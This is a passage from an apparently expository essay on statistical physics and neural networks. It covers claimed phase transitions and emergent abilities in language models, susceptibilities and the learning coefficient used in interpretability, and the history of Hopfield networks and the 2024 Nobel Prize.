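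When they varied the sampling temperature of a small Pythia model, they found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. The output hardly varied below the first peak, was varied but sensible between the two, and became random above the second. They also treated −ln p of a text as its energy and calculated a heat capacity, the change in average energy per unit of temperature. The heat capacity was sometimes negative at low temperatures, which is impossible in a Boltzmann distribution of whole texts but possible with token-by-token sampling.

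Arnold and colleagues suggest that the peak at 0.5 is a crossover. They found a similar peak in a simple model that picks words by frequency and ignores the words before them. Even a single token with two options, whose energies differ by Δ, has a heat capacity that peaks at a temperature of about 0.42Δ. For a million such independent tokens, the peak is a million times as high but just as wide, so it doesn't sharpen as the number of tokens grows.

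Arnold and colleagues also compared versions of the Pythia model saved every 1,000 steps during training. The weights of different layers changed quickly at different times, and one such change, around step 80,000, coincided with a peak in the output. But for short prompts, the peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 each came from a single version with unusual output, and the next version was nearly normal again, so these peaks were outliers rather than changes between two lasting phases. The researchers use "phase transition" for any sudden qualitative shift, so their method finds places to investigate but does not test whether a shift sharpens with size.

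Later work has not filled this gap for trained language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) again looks for changes over training time. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, the scaling formula that a transition in language models should obey, with parameter count as the size. Its models range from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters but come from different families, so they differ in more than size. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) uses the Binder cumulant and other standard tests and reports a transition, but its "language model" is a set of random rules for generating sentences, not a trained network.

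### Jumps that come from the measurement

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, where small language models do no better than chance on a task but larger ones suddenly succeed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create such jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly.

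If an answer of ten tokens counts as correct only when every token is right, and each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the score is q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 3 percent to 11, 35 and 90 percent. For an answer of 100 tokens, the score is below 0.01 percent at q = 0.9 and reaches 37 percent at 0.99. The rise is steeper for longer answers even though the model is the same. Sharpening is therefore convincing evidence of a phase transition only if it appears in a quantity other than the score it is meant to explain, such as the internal variance that Bi and colleagues measured.

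Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Other studies have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models. The bump from induction heads, for example, appears in the loss itself. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reply, that performance on a difficult task stays at chance until the model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Emergence would then depend on how well a model predicts text, whatever its size. This account still does not identify a limit in which the threshold becomes sharp.

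Averaging can also mislead, though it more often hides jumps than creates them. If performance jumps at a different time in each training run, the average over runs rises smoothly. Likewise, a model's total loss can fall smoothly even if it learns many individual skills abruptly at different times. Training only one model of each size can cause the opposite error. If the share of runs that learn a task grows gradually with size, a failure at one size and a success at the next can look like a threshold. Repeating the runs solves this problem. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oskar van der Wal and others in which abilities usually appeared at similar stages across runs, with some clear exceptions.

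### Which changes are phase transitions?

| Change | Control parameter | What grows | Phase transition in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form | none, only time passes | nothing | not shown |
| Grokking late in training | none, only time passes | nothing | not shown |
| Neurons specialize in a two-layer network | noise, data or width | inputs, width and data together | yes, first-order |
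| Transformers learn modular addition | fraction of pairs in training | the modulus, up to 397 | probably, type unknown |
| Attention switches from position to meaning | examples per dimension | dimensions and examples | yes, first-order, for the lowest loss |
| Output changes with the prompt or temperature | number in the prompt, or temperature | nothing | not shown |
| Abilities emerge in larger language models | model size | nothing else | not shown |

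In the last case, model size is already the control parameter, so a strict test would need a second quantity that can grow independently of it. The clear cases all come from solvable models, as does the transition from partial to full representation of features in a narrow layer. The stages that researchers detect in training with the local learning coefficient are changes over time, as is the formation of induction heads.

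## Susceptibility and free energy as measurements of a trained model

Physicists learn about the couplings inside a magnet by applying a weak field and measuring how the magnetization responds. Some interpretability researchers now study trained networks in a similar way, by calculating how one part of the network would respond to a small shift in the training data. A related quantity, the *local learning coefficient*, describes how freely the weights can vary before the loss rises. Both measurements use a Boltzmann distribution over weights near the trained ones.

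### A magnet in a weak field

A magnetic field H adds −HM to the energy of a magnet, where M is the sum of its spins. The average magnetization is then

⟨M⟩ = Σ M exp(−(E − HM)/T) / Σ exp(−(E − HM)/T).

Differentiating with respect to H and setting H to zero gives the susceptibility

χ = ( ⟨M²⟩ − ⟨M⟩² ) / T.

Both averages on the right are taken without a field, and their difference is the variance of M. A magnet whose magnetization fluctuates strongly by itself therefore also responds strongly to a weak field. Physicists call this a *fluctuation–dissipation* relation, and it lets them predict the response from a simulation of the undisturbed magnet.

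The spin triangles show how the response depends on the couplings. At T = 1, all three spins in the unfrustrated triangle point the same way about 95 percent of the time, and χ is 8.6. In the frustrated triangle they do so a third of the time, and χ is 3.7. For three uncoupled spins, χ is exactly 3.

The same calculation works for other quantities. If a perturbation adds hB to the energy, the average of any quantity A changes with h at the rate −Cov(A, B)/T, where the covariance Cov(A, B) = ⟨AB⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨B⟩ measures how A and B vary together.

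### A distribution around the trained weights

Let w* be the weights of a trained network and L(w) the average loss on n examples. Researchers sample weights from

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² ).

The energy is nL(w) and the temperature is 1/β. The last term acts like a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*, and γ is its stiffness. In a language model, exp(−nL) is the probability the model assigns to the whole data set. At β = 1 the formula is therefore Bayes' rule for updating beliefs about the weights, with the spring term as the prior. The result is called the *posterior* distribution.

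The spring keeps this distribution within a single valley of the loss, so responses calculated from it correspond to the lower of a cold spin glass's two susceptibilities, the response inside one valley.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

The free energy of a region around w* is

F = −ln ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the density of the prior. The lower F is, the more of the posterior probability lies in that region. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that for large n

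F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n.

The number λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of one solution. Gardner's volume measured how much of the weight space fits all the examples, while λ measures how fast the volume around one solution shrinks as the tolerated loss decreases. The second term of the formula follows in three steps:

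1. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε it is proportional to ε to the power λ.
2. The factor exp(−nL) is close to its maximum where the excess loss is below about 1/n, and negligible where it is much larger. The integral is therefore about exp(−nL(w*)) times n to the power −λ.
3. Taking minus the logarithm gives nL(w*) + λ ln n.

Watanabe's full expansion has a further term, −(m − 1) ln ln n, when the volume also contains a power of ln(1/ε).

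The formula balances accuracy against simplicity, where a simple solution is one with a small λ. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its λ is 10 lower. With 50,000 examples, the higher loss adds 50 units to A's free energy relative to B's and the smaller λ subtracts 108, so A is more probable under the posterior. At about 117,000 examples, the two are equally probable. With only about 3,300 more, B is 20 times as probable as A. More data can therefore cause a sudden switch in Bayesian learning to a more accurate and more complex solution.

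### Two weights that count as one

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. With d weights, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ because many changes to their weights cancel out. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling all the weights into a neuron, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output.

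*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example K(u,v) = (u + v)², where the excess loss K depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weights with K below ε form a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The table compares the area of this strip, with both weights between −1 and 1, to the area of the disc where u² + v² is below ε.

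| Tolerance ε | Area for u² + v² | Area for (u + v)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.0399 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, so λ is 1. The strip's area shrinks only by a factor of about 10, so λ is 1/2, even though there are two weights.

A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, and a direction with no effect contributes nothing. Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Another advantage of λ, which Lau and colleagues prove, is that it stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of variables.

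The weights that minimize the loss can form curves or surfaces with crossings or sharp points, called singularities. Watanabe used a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka that provides new coordinates in which the loss near a singularity is essentially a product of powers. The exponents determine λ, which is why λ is always a rational number. Finding these coordinates for a real network is hard. For singularities of three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds on λ.

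### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

For a trained network, researchers estimate λ from the average loss of sampled weights. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss K has a probability density proportional to K^(λ−1) exp(−nβK), and its mean is λ/(nβ). Therefore

λ ≈ nβ ( ⟨L(w)⟩ − L(w*) ).

This generalizes the rule from physics that each direction with a quadratic energy has an average energy of T/2. In physical terms, λ is a heat capacity.

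Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n and draw the samples with a method that Max Welling and Yee-Whye Teh proposed in 2011, *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2) [ nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √η × random noise,

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient on a small batch of examples. The gradient moves the weights downhill, the spring pulls them back to w*, and the noise spreads them out. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step.

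The estimates were accurate for deep networks of linear neurons, whose true λ is known from theory. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs.

### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the λ curve to divide training into five stages, then checked what the model had learned in each.

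| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | uses token positions and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | forms induction heads |
| after 17,000 | none found |

Other training runs gave similar divisions. The method requires no prior knowledge of a mechanism, unlike the progress measures Nanda and colleagues derived from a finished algorithm. But it only shows when something changed, so researchers still have to find out what changed.

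Watanabe's theory does not fully explain these stages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent. The theory also compares solutions as the number of examples grows, whereas the experiment followed one network over time. λ has a strict meaning only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network has not reached. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the estimate of λ fell, whereas λ rises in the standard example of a switch between solutions. A drop in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of such stages an open problem.

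As with progress measures, the evidence is mostly retrospective. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

### The susceptibility of an attention head

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the magnet's response formula to the same small language model. They consider mixing a small share h of other data, such as legal texts or computer code, into the training data. This changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is

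χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

As with the magnet, the covariance uses only samples from the undisturbed system, so nobody has to retrain the network on the new mixture.

To study one attention head, they choose φ = L(w) − L(w*) and vary only that head's weights. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, estimates the head's λ. The susceptibility therefore measures how fast this λ would change as the data shift.

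The new data can be as small as a single token in its context. Suppose that changes to a head which raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, and Baker and colleagues interpret this as the head helping to predict the token. A positive χ means that the head suppresses it. (They first subtract each head's average over all tokens, since only the differences between tokens matter.)

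They calculated χ for each of the model's 16 heads and for 20,000 tokens from each data set, which gives a *response matrix* of tokens and heads. For each layer, they looked for the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The strongest combination included all heads about equally and distinguished the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second.

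The next combination separated the two induction heads, and the three first-layer heads that supply them with information, from all the others. In the data, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same five-head circuit appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. Earlier experiments that removed heads had identified this circuit, so the result confirms that the method can recover a known structure. But the combination accounts for only 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, and it would have been easy to overlook if the circuit had not been known.

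A susceptibility also does not show what would happen if training continued on different data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over weights around the current ones. It also notes that the framework does not test whether the response is reproducible, since there are no separate training runs to compare.

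### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They described each of 780,000 tokens in context by its list of susceptibilities, one for each head, and connected tokens with similar lists. Then they searched for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

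They found 510 clusters. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, whereas "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. The lists thus depend on what a token does in its context, not only on which token it is. About half the clusters, 259, matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger model Pythia-70M. This agreement is useful evidence because autoencoders work on the network's activity, not on changes to its weights. It does not establish a one-to-one match between clusters and features, since a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster.

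The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search in those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models should respond to more patterns, so the search probably missed some. Sampling is harder with more weights, and distances between long lists of numbers are noisier. According to *Math for AI safety*, related estimators have since found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion parameters. Baker and colleagues put the cost of analysing all the heads in one saved version of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at around $5,000. In their January paper, Gordon and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated the method on the largest models.

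### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a shift in the data, one can also ask which shift would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ and write the response as dμ = χ dh, where dh lists the changes to the data and dμ the changes inside the network. The smallest shift that produces a desired change is

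dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none.

They first targeted the induction circuit of the small language model. They selected the tokens most strongly associated with it in the response matrix, then trained new models with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. A factor of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Factors of 2 and 4 made them form earlier, and models trained with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The selected tokens were largely repetitions, though, so anyone who knows what induction heads do could have guessed that removing those tokens from the loss would stop the heads from forming.

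In a second experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting. When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula gives more posterior weight to the one with the smaller λ, by a factor of n to the power of the difference in λ. Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise λ for one solution more than for the other, then added more examples like these.

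They trained 100 new models on each data set and tested them on the sequences left out of the training data. Models that check the nesting get these right, unlike models that count.

| Added examples | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.310 |
| almost nested | more counting | 0.004 |
| almost equal numbers | more nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes had the intended effect, but only the first worked for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" examples raised λ for models that check the nesting and hardly affected it for models that count. The "almost equal" examples should have raised λ for models that count, but λ fell in all models, especially those that check the nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a formula that is exact only for very small shifts. The experiment therefore supports the method for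 finding influential examples more than it supports the theory of why those examples work.

### A test in a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared the geometry of the loss with a mechanism they had identified independently. They tested Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 versions saved during training, on a task that requires closing nested brackets of four types. The final model predicts the right closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal too.

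The model has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one feed-forward layer each, or 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed and altered the outputs of these components and identified 26 that work in five stages. The stages encode the brackets, track which ones are open, read off the type that has to be closed, translate it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Removing the directions that represent the open brackets reduced accuracy on new sequences from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random directions hardly changed it.

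They then measured how quickly the predictions change when the weights of each component move slightly, using the trace of the *Fisher information matrix*, a measure of total curvature. A component that matters more should have a higher curvature and a larger effect when removed. They compared how the two quantities changed between successive saved versions, after correcting for overall loss, weight size and training time. The median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of the components.

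| Change in a component's curvature, compared with the change in | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| the effect of removing the same component | 0.51 |
| the median effect across all components | 0.50 |
| the effect of removing a random other component | 0.26 |

A component's curvature thus follows the average course of the whole model almost as closely as the component's own role. Ji and colleagues still found a component-specific part, which was positive for 82 percent of components. In the final model, estimates of λ ranked the components much as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit.

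The test also shows how little the estimate of λ added to ordinary curvature. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate is

½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and s is the inverse temperature times the squared width of the spring's distribution. As s grows, each curved direction's contribution rises from 0 to 1/2. If there were a clear gap between constrained and free directions, the sum would level off at λ. In Pythia-1B there was no such gap, and the estimate kept rising, roughly as s^0.6 between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000. At s = 10,000, the terms beyond curvature changed it by only about 0.03 percent. Within the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, the measurement therefore gave a count of constrained directions that depends on s, not one definite λ.

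At s = 1,000,000, this count correlated more strongly with each component's own role (0.40) than with the average trend (0.13). But for the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the correlation with their own role was only 0.09. These components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which raises the curvature but not the count.

### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues had to restrict their samples to this region by hand, because the standard sampler left it. With the reference settings for SGLD and the smaller of two step sizes, the weights moved by about three times their typical size within 160 steps. None of the 48 sampling runs stayed in the region. The mean loss often fell below the trained model's, because the sampler was in effect training the model further on a small batch. This made nearly all the estimates of λ negative, although the true λ cannot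 be negative.

With an earlier choice of settings, the loss of the whole model on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the sampled networks had lost nearly all of the model's ability to predict closing brackets. A stiffer spring does not solve the problem, because keeping the weights within about 5 percent of their typical size would require raising γ from 100 to around 700,000, and the samples would then reflect the spring and hardly depend on the loss.

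This criticism is serious for estimates in large models, but it does not invalidate every result from such samples. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task, and the small transformer's susceptibilities recovered a circuit known from other experiments. Even in Pythia-1B, the estimates from distant samples had a correlation of 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket, though the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring versions. Such estimates can contain information about a network without measuring the local coefficient that the theory defines.

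### Physics, algebraic geometry and spin glasses

Most of the physics here is more general than spin-glass theory. The Boltzmann distribution, the free energy and the relation between response and fluctuation apply to any system in equilibrium, with or without disorder. Baker and colleagues use the response formula with its exact physical meaning, and they cite a textbook on condensed matter but no work on spin glasses. Gordon and colleagues use the term "spectroscopy" more loosely. A molecule absorbs light at particular frequencies, while their "modes" are statistical patterns in text, which have no frequency.

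The learning coefficient is the coefficient of ln n in the free energy. The free energy comes from physics, but Watanabe needed Hironaka's theorem, from algebraic geometry, to find this coefficient where the loss is not quadratic.

Spin-glass theory has a method similar to sampling around trained weights. Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced it for mean-field spin glasses, as *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) notes, and *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) applies it to perceptrons. The method draws a reference set of weights from the Boltzmann distribution, then calculates the free energy of all other sets of weights at a fixed distance from it. A reference set with many solutions around it lies in a wide, flat minimum.

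The fixed distance has the same purpose as the spring in the network measurements, but the calculation averages over random patterns and over many reference solutions. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) uses the replica method twice for these averages, once for the logarithm of the number of nearby solutions and once for the choice of reference solution. The measurements in language models need neither average, because they concern one trained network and its actual data.

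## How physicists entered the field, and who gets the credit

John Hopfield came to neural networks by way of semiconductors and molecular biology. By the end of the 1960s he had run out of problems in solid-state physics that suited him, according to an essay of his that Quanta Magazine quotes, and he moved on to proteins and DNA. In 1974 he explained why cells copy DNA so accurately. The fit between matching bases would by itself allow about one error in 10,000, but the real rate is about one in 100 million, and Hopfield showed that cells can achieve this by spending energy on correcting errors. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, sees the same approach in the neural network papers, which set most biological detail aside to look for a general principle. (Bialek, a physicist at Princeton, calls Hopfield a mentor and friend.)

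Alessandro Treves, who moved to Israel for his doctorate in the 1980s, recalls that many spin-glass theorists had begun to wonder whether the replica method would lead to anything except endless variants of abstract models (interview in Rajan, Treves and Gaudenzi, 2024, *Reflections on Simplicity and Complexity in Computational Neuroscience*). Hopfield's network was a spin glass that modelled memory, and he had left open questions that the replica method could answer. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the network's capacity in 1985, and Elizabeth Gardner in Edinburgh and Marc Mézard in Paris soon studied the space of possible weights.

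In 1987 and 1988, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky ran a year-long workshop in Jerusalem called Physics and the Brain. Treves describes it as a crash course in neuroscience for passionate but ignorant physicists. The physicists turned simple questions about the brain into Ising models, the only language most of them shared. Some researchers with more realistic models of neurons also came, mostly from North America and mostly not physicists. At the time, Treves thought these researchers' work was routine and unambitious. He now says the main effect of the physicists' models was sociological, because they gave physicists a way into neuroscience and introduced neuroscientists to a physicist's way of thinking. But he does not quite agree with the common view that the models themselves brought little progress.

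### From spin glasses to transformers in one career

Sompolinsky received his doctorate in physics from Bar-Ilan University in 1980 and was teaching there when he began to work on neural networks. By 1986 he was a professor at the Hebrew University, according to the Kempner Institute's *Haim Sompolinsky*. He also worked at Bell Laboratories until 2000, helped found a centre for neural computation in Jerusalem in 1992, and now teaches at Harvard, where one of his courses covers both spin glasses and neural networks.

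He reused the same methods throughout his career. The dynamic theory he helped develop for spin glasses in 1981 became the theory of chaotic networks in 1988. He used the replica method first to study the capacity of the Hopfield network and then to study student networks that learn from a teacher network. In 2021 he and Qianyi Li developed a theory of deep networks, which he and his colleagues extended in 2024 to the attention paths of a simplified transformer. His career shows a continuous line of theory from spin glasses to transformers, but not that the engineers who built transformers used any of it.

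Some physicists helped build working systems. Hopfield was on the staff of Bell Laboratories until 1989, according to AIP's *Hopfield, John J*. In 1987 he and six colleagues there published a study of learning in layered networks. Three of the six, John Denker, Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel, also coauthored Yann LeCun's 1989 paper on a network that read handwritten postal codes. From the mid-1990s, American banks used networks of this kind to read digits on cheques. But LeCun's network learned by backpropagation and did not settle into energy minima.

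The movement also changed neuroscience. Sompolinsky shared the 2024 Brain Prize with Larry Abbott and Terrence Sejnowski, and Mézard points out in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024) that all three trained as physicists. Patrick Charbonneau and Francesco Zamponi are compiling an oral history that contains more first-hand accounts. CAPHÉS's *The History of Replica Symmetry Breaking in Physics* lists nearly 70 scientists who took part, among them Sompolinsky, Gutfreund and Mézard. Charbonneau mentions in Charbonneau Lab's *Nobel Prize for Prof. John Hopfield* (2024) that he recorded the first interview with Hopfield.

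### Associative memories before 1982

Others had built associative memories from neurons and compared neurons to magnets before Hopfield. In 1955 B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley compared memory to the way a magnet stays magnetized after the field is gone. In 1972 Kaoru Nakano, Shun-ichi Amari, Teuvo Kohonen and the neuroscientist James Anderson separately described associative memories that store items by adding up correlations, as Hopfield's later did. In 1974 the physicist William Little treated a network of neurons as an Ising model.

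| Model | How a neuron responds to its input | Which neurons update | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohonen and Anderson, 1972 | in proportion | all at once | a cue retrieves its paired item, with crosstalk |
| Nakano, 1972 | by a threshold | all at once | part of a pattern retrieves the rest |
| Amari, 1972 | by a threshold | all at once | patterns become stable states, and a condition for storing many of them |
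| Little, 1974 | at random, with a probability that depends on the input | all at once | activity can persist, much as a magnet keeps its order |
| Hopfield, 1982 | by a threshold | one at a time | an energy falls until the network settles, and a capacity of about 0.15 patterns per neuron |

Amari's network is the closest to Hopfield's, and some researchers call both the Amari–Hopfield network. Hopfield's main addition was the energy function. It requires symmetric weights and neurons that update one at a time, whereas Amari's neurons all update at once.

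The energy function also made the network much easier to analyse. Little's earlier work had connected neurons to statistical mechanics, but it described a network by a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, which has 2¹⁰⁰ rows for 100 neurons. Hopfield's energy is a single sum over pairs of neurons, with the same form as the energy of a spin glass, so physicists could immediately apply the methods they used for spin glasses. Bialek describes the restriction to symmetric weights as a step backward that made progress possible.

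Physicists had also heard about memory in neural networks before. In 1973 Leon Cooper, known for his work on superconductivity, spoke at a Nobel symposium about how synapses could store memories. Hopfield gave a talk about hemoglobin at the same meeting.

When Hopfield won the Nobel Prize, Amari credited him in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari* (2024) with proposing associative memory in neural networks, estimating its capacity by simulation and attracting many theoretical physicists to the field. Amari did not claim priority, adding only that research on neural networks partly began in Japan. Engineers came very close to the Hopfield network without using spin-glass theory, but the exact theory of the network's capacity depended on it.

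### The Nobel Prize of 2024

In October 2024 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The committee explained its reasons in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It considered the connection to physics obvious from two of Hopfield's equations. One gives the input to a neuron and has the same form as the equation for the field acting on an atom in Pierre Weiss's theory of magnets. The other gives the network's energy. The committee credited Hinton with the Boltzmann machine, the faster learning rule for its restricted version, and the pretraining of deep networks, among other work. It also acknowledged that the original Boltzmann machine had little practical use at first.

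Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning wins the 2024 physics Nobel* (2024) reports that the choice surprised many people, including Hinton, who said he was "flabbergasted". Some physicists complained on social media that the work was not physics. The next day, half of the chemistry prize went to the developers of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures, and some people joked that ChatGPT should win the literature prize.

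Bialek replies that the boundaries of physics have always moved. Physicists once derided research on solids as "squalid state physics", and for decades general relativity belonged more to mathematics departments. Francesca Mignacco, who worked with Sompolinsky on attention paths, told Physics Today that disciplines differ in their methods and mindsets. Her argument is a good defence of Hopfield's model, since physicists analysed it with the same equations as a magnet and found phases in it. It is a weaker defence of backpropagation, which is an application of the chain rule. New Humanist's *Why was the Nobel Prize in Physics for 2024 so controversial?* (2024) explains Hinton's contribution as an algorithm that reduces errors much as physical systems minimize energy. Described that way, the connection to physics is only an analogy, because any method that minimizes something would qualify.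 The Boltzmann machine has a much stronger connection because it uses the Boltzmann distribution.

The dispute over credit was harsher. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already traced Hopfield's network back to Amari in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). In the online thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), he called the award a "Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He accused both winners of republishing methods from Ukraine and Japan without citing the originals, even in later surveys. Stephen Grossberg, who has worked on neural networks since 1957, argued in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024) that neither winner had discovered the models in question. He named Amari (1967), Paul Werbos (1974) and David Parker (1982) as earlier inventors of backpropagation.

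Sara Solla, a physicist who worked with Hopfield at Bell Laboratories, answered that Grossberg was comparing his work with Hopfield's 1984 paper and ignoring the 1982 one. In 1983, Grossberg and Michael Cohen published an energy-like function for a broad class of networks with continuous neurons, including Hopfield's 1984 network. But Hopfield had already published the energy function for two-valued neurons in 1982.

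The committee's report cites earlier work on backpropagation by Seppo Linnainmaa and Werbos. It states that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams reinvented the method in 1986, and credits them with showing what hidden layers could learn with it. The report names Nakano, Amari and Little only in its reference list, as sources for a sentence about networks inspired by magnetic systems. That description fits Little, but Nakano and Amari were engineers who worked with threshold elements. It is therefore reasonable to complain that the committee gave all three too little attention, but similar results published ten years apart are not enough to prove the much more serious charge of plagiarism. Bialek thinks that different communities often reach the same idea by different paths.

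### Physicists at AI companies

In 2006 Bialek and his colleagues found that an Ising model with pairwise couplings describes the joint activity of small groups of retinal neurons surprisingly well. Sejnowski showed Bialek emails he had exchanged with Hinton, in which both were delighted that real brains might be Boltzmann machines after all. Bialek calls that conclusion a bit of an extrapolation.

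Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked with spin models before he worked on language models. He did his doctorate at Princeton, with Bialek as one of his advisers, and in 2014 he coauthored a paper that fitted models of this type to more than 100 neurons in a salamander's retina. The model's energy has a coupling for every pair of neurons, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and an extra term that depends on how many neurons fire at once. The couplings come from the data rather than being drawn at random.

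He was also one of the ten authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in 2020. The first author, Jared Kaplan, was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had doctorates in physics. The team found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. When only size limits the model, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent.

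The paper compares these laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are. Physicists later explained the gas law by the motion of molecules, but Kaplan and his coauthors noted that language models still lacked such an explanation. They had fitted the power laws to measurements, without using spin-glass theory. The physicists' training may have made them more likely to look for simple laws in a complicated system, but this is hard to prove, and the paper had six other authors.

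### Other ancestors of the language model

Quanta Magazine traces the success of today's generative models to the physicists who studied spin glasses in the 1970s. But several components of a language model have a different history.

Layered networks that learn from examples go back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957. Linnainmaa described the method behind backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already used preceding text to predict what comes next in 1948, when he generated imitation English by choosing each letter or word according to the ones before it. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word. Attention came from machine translation, where in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio let a network learn which words of the original sentence to draw on for each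 word of the translation. The match between attention and a Hopfield network became known only in 2020.

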